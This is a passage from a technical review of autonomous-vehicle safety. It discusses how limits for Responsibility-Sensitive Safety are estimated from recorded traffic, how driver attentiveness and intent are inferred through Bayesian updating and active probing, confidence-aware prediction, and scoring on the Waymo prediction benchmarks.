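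A one per cent chance per hour means that the limits are exceeded once every 100 hours on average, but the recording lasted only 63 hours. *What collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable?* (2022), the slides for the same work, lists 1,300 scenarios with a braking car ahead, or 20.6 an hour. One excess in 100 hours is therefore about one in 2,060 scenarios, which is rarer than a sample of 1,300 can be expected to contain. De Gelder and Op den Camp went beyond the sample using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every observation and adds up the bumps. Past the most extreme observation, the estimate depends largely on the width of the bumps. They chose one per cent because of the size of their dataset, and said that a large deployment might need a much lower figure. At one per cent, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would go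 outside the limits about 100 times a day.

Someone still has to choose the percentile. *Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Parameter Ranges Using Real-World Traffic Data* (Nakamura, Muslim et al., 2022) studies 960 cut-ins and 6,442 decelerations on Japanese highways, and at least makes the choice explicit by drawing on the levels of risk that people accept in other fields.

Other researchers have calibrated RSS itself. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) describes an optimisation method that fits the parameters to both safe and safety-critical driving, and evaluates it on data from Los Angeles. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, used 6,146 car-following scenarios from Shanghai freeways, including 223 near-crashes. They found the original rules too cautious, so they replaced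 the ego vehicle's maximum acceleration in the formula with its acceleration a moment earlier, and added a small standstill gap. In the example above, a car that isn't accelerating would need 35 metres plus that gap, instead of 40.4 metres.

Hassanin and colleagues then put the rules into two common types of speed controller and compared them with the human drivers. RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes less severe. With one of the controllers, the modified rules raised the average shortest time to collision in most near-crashes from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds. (Time to collision is how long two cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed.) This change is attractive because it does not lower P(A). It replaces a pessimistic assumption about the ego vehicle, whose acceleration its engineers control, and assumes nothing more about anyone else.

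### Counting a one-in-10,000 event

Suppose the car ahead brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared in 1 of every 10,000 braking scenarios. A recording like TNO's, with 1,300 scenarios, would contain 0.13 such events on average, and there is an 88 per cent chance that it would contain none. If it did contain none, an engineer could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 434, which is 23 times the true rate.

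If the recording happens to contain one event, the obvious estimate of the rate is 1 in 1,300, which is nearly eight times too high, and the two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 233. The table gives the one-sided upper limit, which is required for a safety bound, for longer recordings that contain the expected number of events.

| Braking scenarios | Hours at 20.6 per hour | Hard-braking events seen | 95 per cent upper limit on the rate |
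|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 63 | 0 | 1 in 434 |
| 1,300 | 63 | 1 | 1 in 274 |
| 30,000 | 1,460 | 3 | 1 in 3,870 |
| 100,000 | 4,850 | 10 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 48,500 | 100 | 1 in 8,470 |

An estimate within about 20 per cent of the true value requires 48,500 hours of driving, which is more than 16 years at eight hours every day. A fleet could collect this much data in weeks, unlike a university with a drone.

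The short recording gives a weak bound on safety. If the engineer uses 1 in 434 as the chance that the driver breaks the assumption, and doesn't know what happens when the driver does, the lower bound on the vehicle's probability of staying safe is about 0.9977 per scenario. This is so even if the vehicle never fails while the driver keeps to the assumption. Over 100 braking scenarios, or about five hours of driving, the bound falls to 0.79, whereas the true rate would give 0.99.

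Real recordings are weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests. The arithmetic treats every scenario as independent, but a few drivers may produce most of the 1,300 scenarios, and one habitual late braker can account for several events. Measurement error also matters more as events get rarer. A tracker that wrongly reports hard braking once in 10,000 scenarios would double the apparent rate if real hard braking were equally rare.

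### Limits that depend on the situation

A driver approaching a green light on an empty road is less likely to brake hard than one approaching a queue, so using the same braking limit for both leaves a larger gap than necessary on the empty road. Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, used 556 recorded trips through a junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to learn how hard a driver might brake given the car's speed, its distance from the junction, the state of the light and the length of the queue.

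Sohani and colleagues needed examples of behaviour that no human would show for their classifier, but recordings don't contain any. They wrote down driving norms, such as keeping close to the speed limit, fitted the numbers in them to the recorded trips, and had software generate trips that broke the norms. They acknowledged that a real person might break a norm as well. This is a serious weakness for a safety bound, because the method may label drivers who break the norms as not human, and those are the drivers the engineer is worried about.

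*Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen, Dathathri and colleagues, 2020) also learns limits that change with the situation, but starts from the controller being verified. The software draws a boundary that contains all the recorded human behaviour. A search program then looks for a collision that behaviour inside the boundary could cause. If it finds one, the software redraws the boundary to exclude that behaviour where it can, while keeping all the recorded behaviour inside, and the search starts again. The limits therefore become tight only where looser ones would allow a collision. Chen and colleagues applied this method to a lane change next to a human driver, using real driving data.

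They also proved how far to trust the result. If a single boundary uses p features of the situation and the data contain N independent samples of human behaviour, the probability that more than a fraction ε of new behaviour falls outside is at most

Σ (from j = 0 to p + 2) of C(N, j) · εʲ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from N. With five features, it takes about 131,000 samples to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. A limit fixed in advance needs 30,000 samples without a violation, so flexible limits have a price in data. The samples also have to be independent. Chen and colleagues worked with snapshots of moving cars, and two snapshots of the same car a moment apart are nearly the same observation.

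### How people follow each other

Hard braking is rare, but other assumptions often fail. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, measured following distances in two American recordings from June 2005, one of 2,442 vehicles on Lankershim Boulevard and one of 6,101 vehicles on US Highway 101. They counted a distance as safe if the driver behind could avoid a collision when the car ahead braked fully. They assumed that both cars could brake at 8 metres per second squared and that the driver behind took two seconds to respond.

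By this measure, 51.6 per cent of the driving on the boulevard and 61.0 per cent on the highway was too close, excluding cars with more than five times the safe distance. The result depends on the two-second response time, which Althoff and Lösch chose as a compromise between the roughly one second most people take to react and the 2.2 or 2.3 seconds they take to brake fully. With the 0.3-second response time assumed for an automated car, the same distances were too short only 3.3 per cent of the time on the boulevard and 1.1 per cent on the highway.

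So if a contract assumes that the driver behind keeps a safe distance, people break it during more than half of ordinary driving. If we set the probability of safety to zero whenever they do, the lower bound on overall safety falls below 0.5. That is absurdly low, because nearly all tailgating ends without a crash. A short gap does harm only if the car ahead brakes hard before the gap opens again. The most useful quantity to measure here is p₂, the probability of safety when someone breaks the assumption, but half an hour of video from a boulevard isn't enough to estimate it.

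### Cameras inside the car

Video of traffic shows what cars do but rarely what their drivers are looking at. Certad and colleagues set no limit on response time because their dataset had no information about it. Researchers in the United States have instead recorded volunteers for months with cameras in their cars.

The first large project was the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which followed 241 drivers around Washington, DC, for about two million miles and recorded 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (2006), Klauer, Dingus and colleagues compared the moments before these events with about 20,000 moments of ordinary driving. Glances away from the road that added up to more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, and drowsiness increased it by a factor of four to six.

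The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) recorded more than 3,500 drivers over some 35 million miles. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) analysed 905 crashes from these recordings. During ordinary driving, drivers were doing something distracting 52 per cent of the time, a figure that includes talking to passengers and adjusting the radio. They were using a hand-held phone 6.4 per cent of the time and texting 1.9 per cent of the time.

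Dingus and colleagues reported the danger as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an activity just before a crash with its odds in ordinary driving. Their baseline was alert, attentive and sober driving. The ratio was 2.0 for distraction of any kind, 3.6 for hand-held phones, 6.1 for texting and 12.2 for dialling. But the drivers had only one such crash in about 39,000 miles, so even those with several times the normal risk would go thousands of miles between crashes. This suggests that p₂ is high for inattention as well, although this is partly because other drivers got out of the way.

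SHRP2 finished recording in 2013, and phone habits have changed since. The US road-safety agency NHTSA reported in *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2021* that 3.4 per cent of drivers were visibly handling a device, up from 1.5 per cent in 2012. Its observers stood at junctions and watched drivers who had stopped, so the figure may not apply to drivers at speed.

A population rate suits a lower bound over many encounters, provided that the population matches the traffic the car will meet. The 100-Car volunteers came from one metropolitan area, and a car in rural Montana or Mumbai will encounter drivers with other habits. The rate should also measure how often drivers break the contract's assumption, which is different from how often they are distracted. If a contract assumes that an oncoming driver responds within a second and a half, a driver who is texting can still meet that limit by looking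 up in time, while one who is watching the road but lost in thought may miss it.

A population rate does little to help a car decide whether to turn now. Suppose 6.4 per cent of oncoming drivers are holding a phone, and the ego vehicle sees one of them drift within the lane. If drifting is five times as common among drivers holding phones as among other drivers, the odds that this driver is holding one rise from 0.068 to 0.34, a probability of about 25 per cent. The volunteers' cameras pointed at their own faces, so the ego vehicle cannot use those recordings to determine where the driver in the next car is looking.

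### Wide limits and full lanes

Engineers could make violations almost impossible by assuming worst-case behaviour from everyone. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, points out that a car required to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead in any situation would have to assume that every vehicle could brake like a race car, and so would keep extremely long following distances.

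This causes the most trouble when merging. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and the lane carries 2,000 cars an hour, there is a car every 36 metres on average. With a braking limit of 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 40.4 metres in front of it. If it must also leave the driver behind a two-second gap, that adds 40 metres. Including 5 metres for the car itself, it needs an opening of about 85 metres, and it could wait a very long time for one in this lane.

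Althoff and Lösch found that just after a merge, the new gap was too short for a human response time in 48 per cent of cases on the boulevard and 79 per cent on the highway. Some drivers moved into gaps that were already unsafe. For an automated car with a response time of 0.3 seconds, the shares of gaps that were too short fell to 11 and 14 per cent, and Althoff and Lösch concluded that such cars could fit into existing traffic.

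This is encouraging, but it depends on both cars being able to brake equally hard. An automated car then needs a gap of only 6 metres when both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. If it can guarantee braking of only 4 metres per second squared while the car ahead may brake at 8, as in the RSS example, it needs about 40 metres.

Raising the braking limit from TNO's value of 5.47 m/s² to the German value of 10 m/s² lengthens the RSS gap from 28.8 metres to 45.4. Drivers will exceed the higher limit less often, but 63 hours of recording is too little to measure how much less. The extra 16.6 metres is also enough room for another car to pull in, after which the ego vehicle has to drop back to restore the gap.

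## Experiments that infer intent and attentiveness

An autonomous car waiting to turn left needs to determine whether a particular oncoming driver is watching the road, and it can't do so from population rates of inattention. Researchers have tried to infer this mostly from how people move, and sometimes from where they look.

Brown and colleagues treat estimating intent and estimating distraction as separate tasks, but researchers often use Bayes' rule for both.

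### Updating a belief about one driver

The calculation starts with a prior, the probability that a driver is attentive before there is any evidence about that driver. Suppose 80 per cent of oncoming drivers are attentive. The software also needs a model of how attentive and distracted drivers act. Suppose that when the ego vehicle creeps forward half a metre, an attentive driver ignores it 30 per cent of the time and otherwise slows down, while a distracted driver ignores it 90 per cent of the time.

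The ego vehicle creeps forward, and the oncoming driver doesn't react. Of every 100 drivers, 80 are attentive, and 24 of those would not react. The other 20 are distracted, and 18 of those would not react. So 24 of the 42 drivers who don't react are attentive, and the probability that the oncoming driver is attentive falls from 80 to 57 per cent. A reaction would have raised it to 97 per cent.

In general, if φ is the hidden state (here, attentive or distracted), x the positions and speeds, and u the action the driver takes, the new belief is

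b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) · P(u | x, φ),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the prior for the next observation. A second ignored nudge would lower the probability of attentiveness to 31 per cent, if the driver's two responses were independent. They probably aren't, because an attentive driver who thought the first nudge was harmless will probably think the same of the second. Software that treats them as independent becomes too sure too quickly.

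Brown and colleagues call this recursive estimation. They point out that it can retain useful information from much earlier but may be slow to discard it when a driver's behaviour changes. This delay matters when estimating attentiveness, because a driver who has watched the road for ten minutes can suddenly pick up a phone.

The result also depends on the prior. If the engineers had started from 99 per cent, the same ignored nudge would have left the probability at 97 per cent. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) warned that a robot with a wrong prior, or a wrong model of how people act, may confidently plan unsafe motions. Their robot plans for every action whose probability is above a chosen cut-off, rather than relying on the exact probabilities. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the ego vehicle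 in the example would plan for both a reaction and no reaction with either prior.

In one experiment, a robot's software assumed that a person was walking to one of two places, but the person walked straight between them. The software predicted a region where the person might go. This prediction was more robust to the mistaken assumption than ordinary Bayesian prediction, and the region was smaller than the set of everywhere the person could have gone. But the method doesn't attach a probability to the region, so it can't supply a number for the lower bound on safety.

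### The noisily rational model

The 30 and 90 per cent above are invented. Researchers often calculate such figures from a noisily rational model, in which people usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over every action u′ the person could take. Q(x, u) measures how good action u is for the person in situation x, including what is likely to follow. Suppose that braking at a yellow light is worth 2 to a driver and driving on is worth 1. With β at 1, the odds of braking are e to 1, so the driver brakes 73 per cent of the time. With β at 5, it is 99 per cent, and with β at 0.1 it is 52 per cent. At β = 0 the driver chooses at random, and as β grows the driver nearly always takes the best action.

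Only the product of β and Q affects the probabilities, so doubling every Q and halving β leaves them the same. Values of β therefore can't be compared across papers. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) also defines β the other way round, so a large value means low confidence.

*SHARP* (2021), a paper on planning around people, gives two common names for β, "rationality coefficient" and "model confidence". A low value may mean that the driver is erratic, as the first name suggests, or that the engineers are wrong about what the driver wants, as the second suggests. A driver who stops at a green light for an ambulance is behaving sensibly, but will look irrational if Q doesn't account for ambulances.

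Engineers usually estimate the values behind Q by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is a good choice. The function might add points for keeping near the speed limit and staying in lane, and subtract points for getting close to another car.

### Nudging a driver to see who is watching

An attentive driver on an empty road behaves much like a distracted one, so watching them reveals little. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had the car take actions that attentive and distracted drivers would respond to differently. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for two possibilities is 1 bit when both are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The planner searches for actions that reduce the expected entropy of its belief about the driver.

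In the invented example, a belief of 80 per cent has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The nudge reduces the entropy to 0.54 bits on average, although an ignored nudge lowers the belief to 57 per cent and raises the entropy to 0.99 bits. If the ego vehicle instead sat still for a second, 95 per cent of attentive drivers and 99 per cent of distracted ones would hold a steady speed, so the expected reduction in entropy would be less than 0.01 bits.

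To choose its actions, the software has to predict how each type of driver would respond. Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from people driving in a simulator, then manually reduced its weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. This is a crude model of distraction, because someone reading a text message still cares about crashing but hasn't seen the other car. They also assumed that the driver knows the autonomous car's next few moves.

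The car tested other drivers by edging into the lane of a car beside it on a highway, braking slightly in front of a car behind it, and inching into an intersection. Its planner weighed the information it could gain about the driver against its ordinary driving goals, including safety. In the passive version used for comparison, the car avoided collisions and updated its belief about the driver from whatever the driver happened to do.

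Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions in the attentive runs, and to play a game on a phone in the distracted runs. Every participant drove in both states with both versions of the car.

Averaged across the active and passive cars, the software gave "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. Estimates were more accurate with the active car in both states. Attentive drivers kept further from a car that nudged in or braked, and tended to slow down and let the car through at the intersection. These differences were hard to see with the passive car.

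The differences between conditions were highly significant (p < 0.0001). With only eight people, this is presumably largely due to the many moments recorded in each drive, which are far from independent. The result convincingly demonstrates that probing reveals more than watching, but it is weak evidence of how often the method would be right on a road, where nobody has told the driver whether to pay attention and a mistake can injure someone.

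Using the belief in a safety bound also requires it to be well calibrated, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also distracted people in half the runs, a proportion unlikely to match any particular road.

### Whether a car should test people

Probing reveals a distracted driver because that driver doesn't respond as the situation gets worse. Suppose an autonomous car and a human-driven car behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart. The autonomous car slows by 1 metre per second squared for two seconds, then holds its speed. If the driver behind hasn't reacted four seconds after the slowing began, the gap is down to 24 metres. The probe provides evidence that the driver is distracted, but it also shortens the gap by a fifth for a driver who is less able to respond than an attentive one.

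Sadigh and colleagues kept collision avoidance in the planner's goals for this reason. When participants were distracted, the car moved back to its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the intersection. However, the researchers set the balance between gathering information and driving goals by experiment, which does not guarantee safety. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which includes the same study, reports that the car's ordinary reward function sometimes led it dangerously close to the human's car, or even into collisions.

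A contract may rule out some probes. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car may not drift towards a neighbour once the sideways distance is unsafe, so it can nudge only while it still has room. If a nudge makes a startled driver swerve into a third car, it is hard to argue that the ego vehicle didn't cause the collision. An engineer who uses probing to raise the bound must also subtract the risk that the probe adds.

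Fairness is harder to settle. Human drivers often inch forward at junctions, and most people would accept the same from a machine. Braking on a highway to test whether the driver behind is awake seems much less acceptable, because that driver bears most of the risk and hasn't agreed to it. Sadigh and colleagues did not test how people feel about being probed, and noted that a defensive driver might respond by becoming more aggressive. People might also learn that the car backs down when they ignore it. An ignored nudge would then be weaker evidence about attentiveness, and the software's 30 per cent figure would be out of date.

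Some probes can also help the other driver. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the autonomous car slowed down and moved aside to test whether a neighbouring driver intended to merge. A driver who did then began merging, which revealed the intention and let the driver finish the merge sooner.

More recent work explicitly limits the risk of a probe. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, divide a driver's behaviour into intents, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and then into ways of carrying out each intent, such as braking gently or suddenly. The software updates its estimates of both with Bayes' rule. Before it probes, it simulates many possible futures and averages the penalties of the worst ones. This average, called the conditional value-at-risk, must stay below a fixed threshold.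 With 100 simulated futures and a setting of 5 per cent, the software averages the worst five.

In simulated merges and junctions without signals, the car succeeded more often and finished sooner than the comparison methods. The risk limit improves on a balance set by trial and error, but it depends on the simulated futures being realistic and can't protect against an intent missing from the list. The paper describes the limit as keeping probes within human risk tolerance, though an engineer sets the number and the people in the tests were simulated. The car is also designed to "gently steer" people's decisions, which raises a bigger question of consent than a nudge that only tests them.

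### Predictions that widen when people surprise the model

A car can also respond to uncertainty by leaving more room. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how well the model currently explains a person's behaviour, and updates it as the person moves.

Suppose the software gives equal probability to β = 0.1 and β = 5 for the driver at the yellow light. It predicts a 76 per cent chance of braking, but the driver goes through the light. This had a 47.5 per cent chance under the low β and a 0.7 per cent chance under the high one, so the probability of the low β rises from 50 to 99 per cent. At the next yellow light, the software predicts only a 53 per cent chance of braking, and the car has to prepare for both outcomes.

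Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β. After each update, they moved the probabilities of these values slightly back towards equal, so that old observations counted for less. This lets confidence in the model recover when the person's behaviour starts to fit it again.

The robot, a small four-rotor drone, flew across a room where a person was walking. Its software assumed that the person would walk directly to a known destination. Sixteen people walked in three setups, producing 48 recorded paths. In one setup, they walked straight to the destination. In another, they walked around a coffee spill that the software didn't know about. In the last, they visited two known destinations and then returned to the start, which the software did not count as a destination.

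The researchers replayed these paths while a simulated drone flew through the room, and compared the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. On the straight walk, all three drones did about equally well. With the spill, the drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the two with a fixed β, which came closer to the person. With the unknown destination, the distances were similar, but the updating drone was several seconds faster. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

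These tests show that one number can make a robot more careful at the right moments, and sometimes faster. But the recorded people couldn't react to the simulated drone, and the method assumes that people won't react to the robot. That assumption is reasonable for a drone moving at 0.25 metres per second, but not for two cars at a merge, where each driver responds to the other.

The paper also offers a probabilistic safety certificate. A controller keeps the drone within a known distance of its planned path, despite disturbances such as wind, and the planner rejects any point on the path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1 per cent. To save time, the software uses the highest probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. If a path has a 0.8 per cent risk at each of ten moments, it passes, but the true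 risk could be anywhere from 0.8 to 8 per cent. A safety certificate needs an upper bound on the risk, but this approximation gives a lower bound. The researchers argue that constant replanning makes up for this. That is plausible for a slow drone that can change course in time, but a car halfway across an oncoming lane has fewer options.

### From drones to traffic

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, adapted the idea to drivers who respond to each other. Their software infers β together with the driver's role, which is either a leader, who expects others to make room, or a follower, who makes room for others. If the driver fits either role well, the car guards only against actions likely for that role. If the driver fits neither, so that β is low for both, the car goes back to guarding against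 anything the driver could physically do.

The experiments simulated 20 interactions for each type of driver at a roundabout and on a highway. When the other driver followed the model, the autonomous car's safety controller at the roundabout stepped in about a fifth as often as under worst-case assumptions. With a distracted driver, imitated by a car that held its controls constant, the safety controller stepped in almost as often as under worst-case assumptions, and there were no collisions. Without β, and with complete trust in the model, the autonomous car collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of the interactions at the roundabout.

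This is a large difference, but 20 interactions without a collision are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate as high as 14 per cent. The researchers also replayed 200 recorded interactions between human drivers. Their method flagged fewer of these as unsafe than the worst-case method did, but still flagged some that the drivers had got through safely.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, did the same for Trajectron++, a neural network that has no Q. The network predicts an average steering and acceleration for the other car, with a spread around each. The software divides each variance by β, which ranges from 1 (full trust) down to a chosen minimum. At their minimum of 0.03, the spread is nearly six times as wide as the network's own.

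They tested this on two rare events from recorded traffic. In one, a car in the right-hand lane starts a U-turn from rest while the ego vehicle approaches at 21 metres per second. The network predicts that the car will stay put or creep forward. As the car starts to turn, β drops and the predictions widen, so the ego vehicle detects a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and brakes comfortably. Without β, it detects the danger at 10 metres and hits the other car, because it needs 22 metres to stop even when braking at 10 metres per second squared. In the other event, a driver fails to yield at a stop sign, and the ego vehicle detects the danger at 48 metres with β and at 6 metres without it.

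A car needs those extra two seconds when someone breaks the contract's assumption, and they could raise p₂, the probability of safety in that case. But Nakamura and Bansal chose the minimum β by hand to make the car safe in these same two events. A fair test would need to include many other rule-breakers and count how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

Their predicted region also comes with no stated probability that the driver stays inside it. At each moment, the software allows only the middle 7.5 per cent of the predicted distribution for each control, because letting the driver hold an extreme value for three seconds already makes the region large. They chose this figure to match regions from an earlier method.

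### When no value of β fits

Sometimes a person does something that the model can't explain at any β. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this with a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). A person pushed the arm down to keep a cup near the table, but the robot's software did not represent distance from the table. Ordinary Bayesian inference would still pick the best of the wrong explanations. With β included, confidence was low for every explanation, which indicated that the right one was missing.

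The right next action for the robot depends on how its software treats low confidence. In the method of Fisac and colleagues, a β of zero means that the person picks a new direction at random at every step. Because random steps partly cancel out, ten steps of half a metre typically leave the person about 1.6 metres from the start, while someone walking straight to an unknown destination would be 5 metres away. Even the least confident prediction can therefore give too little probability to the person walking straight. The method of Tian and colleagues avoids this by spreading the probability over whole paths and guarding against the most extreme controls in any path that remains likely. The method of Nakamura and Bansal does not lower β below a minimum, so its prediction does not cover a driver whose behaviour is stranger than that minimum allows.

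The opposite mistake is more worrying for attentiveness. Bobu and colleagues warn that a wrong model may fit a person's behaviour fairly well, so that the software mistakes the error for slight noise. A driver who is texting on a straight road at a steady speed fits the model of a careful driver almost perfectly, so β stays high until a careful driver would have braked. The simulated distracted driver in the roundabout was detectable because the model predicted a reaction that didn't happen. Movement alone can't provide this evidence without a nudge or some other event that calls for a reaction.

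### Eyes and heads

Systems can use cameras inside a car to look for inattention before the driver misses anything. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) reports a system that recognised distracted behaviour with 96.8 per cent accuracy on one standard image dataset and 94.3 per cent on another. The paper also describes poor performance across datasets as a critical bottleneck. Such datasets lack variety in drivers, clothing and conditions.

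Accuracy is much lower in ordinary driving. In *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection*, Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah (2025) trained three video-recognition networks to sort five-second clips, recorded in people's own cars, into six classes, including normal driving, head turned, grooming and hands off the wheel. The best network was right 55.3 per cent of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with those from the staged collections, which used different classes, but the drop is large enough to matter.

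A driver who turns to check a mirror or watch a pedestrian looks much like one who has stopped paying attention. To give the network information about what the driver might be looking at, Dontoh and colleagues stacked video of the road ahead with the video of the driver. This raised one network's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, lowered another's by 7.2 and slightly lowered the best one's. The extra information seems useful, but stacking the videos is evidently a poor way to supply it. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) addresses the more specific problem of identifying what in the scene the driver is looking at.

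False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose a camera catches 90 per cent of drivers who are holding a phone and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. If 6.4 per cent of drivers are holding a phone, as in the American recordings, only 38 per cent of the flagged drivers are holding one.

Drivers can also look at the road while thinking about something else. *EyeCue* (2026) tries to detect this by comparing the driver's gaze with video from the driver's viewpoint. It was more reliable on rural roads than in cities or on highways, and more accurate at night than by day, probably because there was less to look at. It can fail when the gaze data are poor or the scene is complex. The failures in complex scenes are a serious limitation because lapses of attention are most dangerous at busy junctions.

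Researchers can also ask people what they would do. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers computer-generated pictures of a trip in an autonomous car. At each scene, participants chose from actions such as watching the road, taking over or quickly checking their phone. The researchers turned the answers into Markov chains, models in which a driver moves between states with given probabilities. These probabilities varied with the scene, the driver's demographics and how much information the car displayed. Such a survey is a cheap way to find out what affects attentiveness, but people may not do in a car what they say they would do, and they may be especially reluctant to admit that they would check their phone.

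All these methods observe the person inside the equipped car. An oncoming driver is harder to see because the windscreen may reflect the sky. Pedestrians are easier to see, but they still appear small. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree, so a head 20 centimetres wide covers about 12 pixels at 30 metres. That may be enough to estimate which way someone is facing, but an eye is only about two pixels wide. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers those 30 metres in just over two seconds.

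Head pose is also ambiguous evidence of what a pedestrian will do. Someone who has seen the car may step out anyway, expecting it to stop, and someone looking at a phone may not plan to cross. Suppose 10 per cent of the people at a kerb are about to step out, and that 40 per cent of those are looking down, compared with 20 per cent of the people who will wait. A lowered head then raises the probability that someone will step out from 10 to 18 per cent. This could justify slowing down a little, but if the car stopped for every lowered head, about four in five stops would be for someone who meant to wait.

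## Learned prediction models scored on recorded traffic

Engineers can train a neural network on recorded traffic instead of writing down what drivers want. The network learns which movements tend to precede a turn, a stop or a step off the kerb. If its probabilities were accurate, it could estimate P(A), the chance that people keep to the contract's assumption, for the particular drivers around the car.

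Much of this work uses recordings from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge, a network receives a map and one second of tracks, and must predict the positions of up to eight road users over the next eight seconds.

### From tracks to possible futures

Parallel ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 challenge on predicting interacting road users. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The network first encodes each map element, such as a stretch of lane, and each road user at each recorded moment as a list of 128 numbers. It then updates these lists by attention, which adds to each list a weighted mixture of the others, with weights learned from data. A car's list draws on the car's own past, then on the map, then on other road users, and the network goes through this sequence twice. The final numbers for an oncoming car can then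 reflect that it is slowing down in a turning lane behind a bus.

The network then outputs six modes, each a path with a confidence score. A mode often corresponds to an intent, such as turning left or going straight, although the network is not given a list of intents.

Training is difficult because each recording shows only one future. If a driver went straight on, the recording doesn't show that the driver might have turned. Most models use winner-take-all training, which corrects only the predicted path closest to the recorded one, so that the other predictions can cover different outcomes. In practice, the model often still predicts several near-copies of one path, with similar confidence scores.

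Parallel ModeSeq puts its modes in order and computes each one with access to those before it, so that the network can avoid repeating them. Training treats the earliest mode that comes close enough to the recorded path as correct and all the others as wrong, including later ones that also came close, which pushes them towards other possible futures. It also penalises the network if a mode that missed the recorded path has a confidence score within 0.1 of the correct mode's score. Six layers refine the modes in turn, and the network re-sorts them by confidence between layers.

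Predictions for several people also have to be consistent with each other. Six modes for each of eight people make 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combinations, and in many of them two people would collide. Parallel ModeSeq predicts six futures for the whole scene and ranks each with a single score. Within each future, attention lets one driver's path depend on another's, so that if one goes first the other waits. This takes about 48 milliseconds per scene, which is fast enough for a moving car. In the interaction tests, a road user still overlapped another object in 19 per cent of the highest-scoring futures.

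### Scores on the Waymo benchmarks

Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* defines the usual scores. Displacement error is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions, either at the final moment or averaged along the path. The benchmark uses the error of the closest of six predictions, so a model can score well with one accurate prediction, even though a planner has no way to identify that prediction in advance.

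The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the six predictions ends close enough to the recorded position. For a car that starts at more than 11 metres per second, the limit is 3.6 metres lengthwise after five seconds and 6 metres after eight. These limits are generous, because in the left turn with an oncoming car 75 metres away, a 3-metre error can make the difference between a safe turn and a crash.

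The ranking is based on soft mAP, which measures how consistently hits come before misses when the predictions for each type of manoeuvre are sorted from most to least confident. A perfect score is 1.

These scores depend heavily on which six paths a model reports. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, trained a model called DONUT-NLL to maximise likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to what the person did. Using the same network each time, they drew samples from its predicted distribution and picked six endpoints to suit each score. When they picked endpoints to cover as many likely outcomes as possible, soft mAP was 0.50 and the final error of the closest path was 1.33 metres. When they picked endpoints to minimise distance, the error fell to 1.03 metres, the lowest in their comparison, but soft mAP fell to 0.16.

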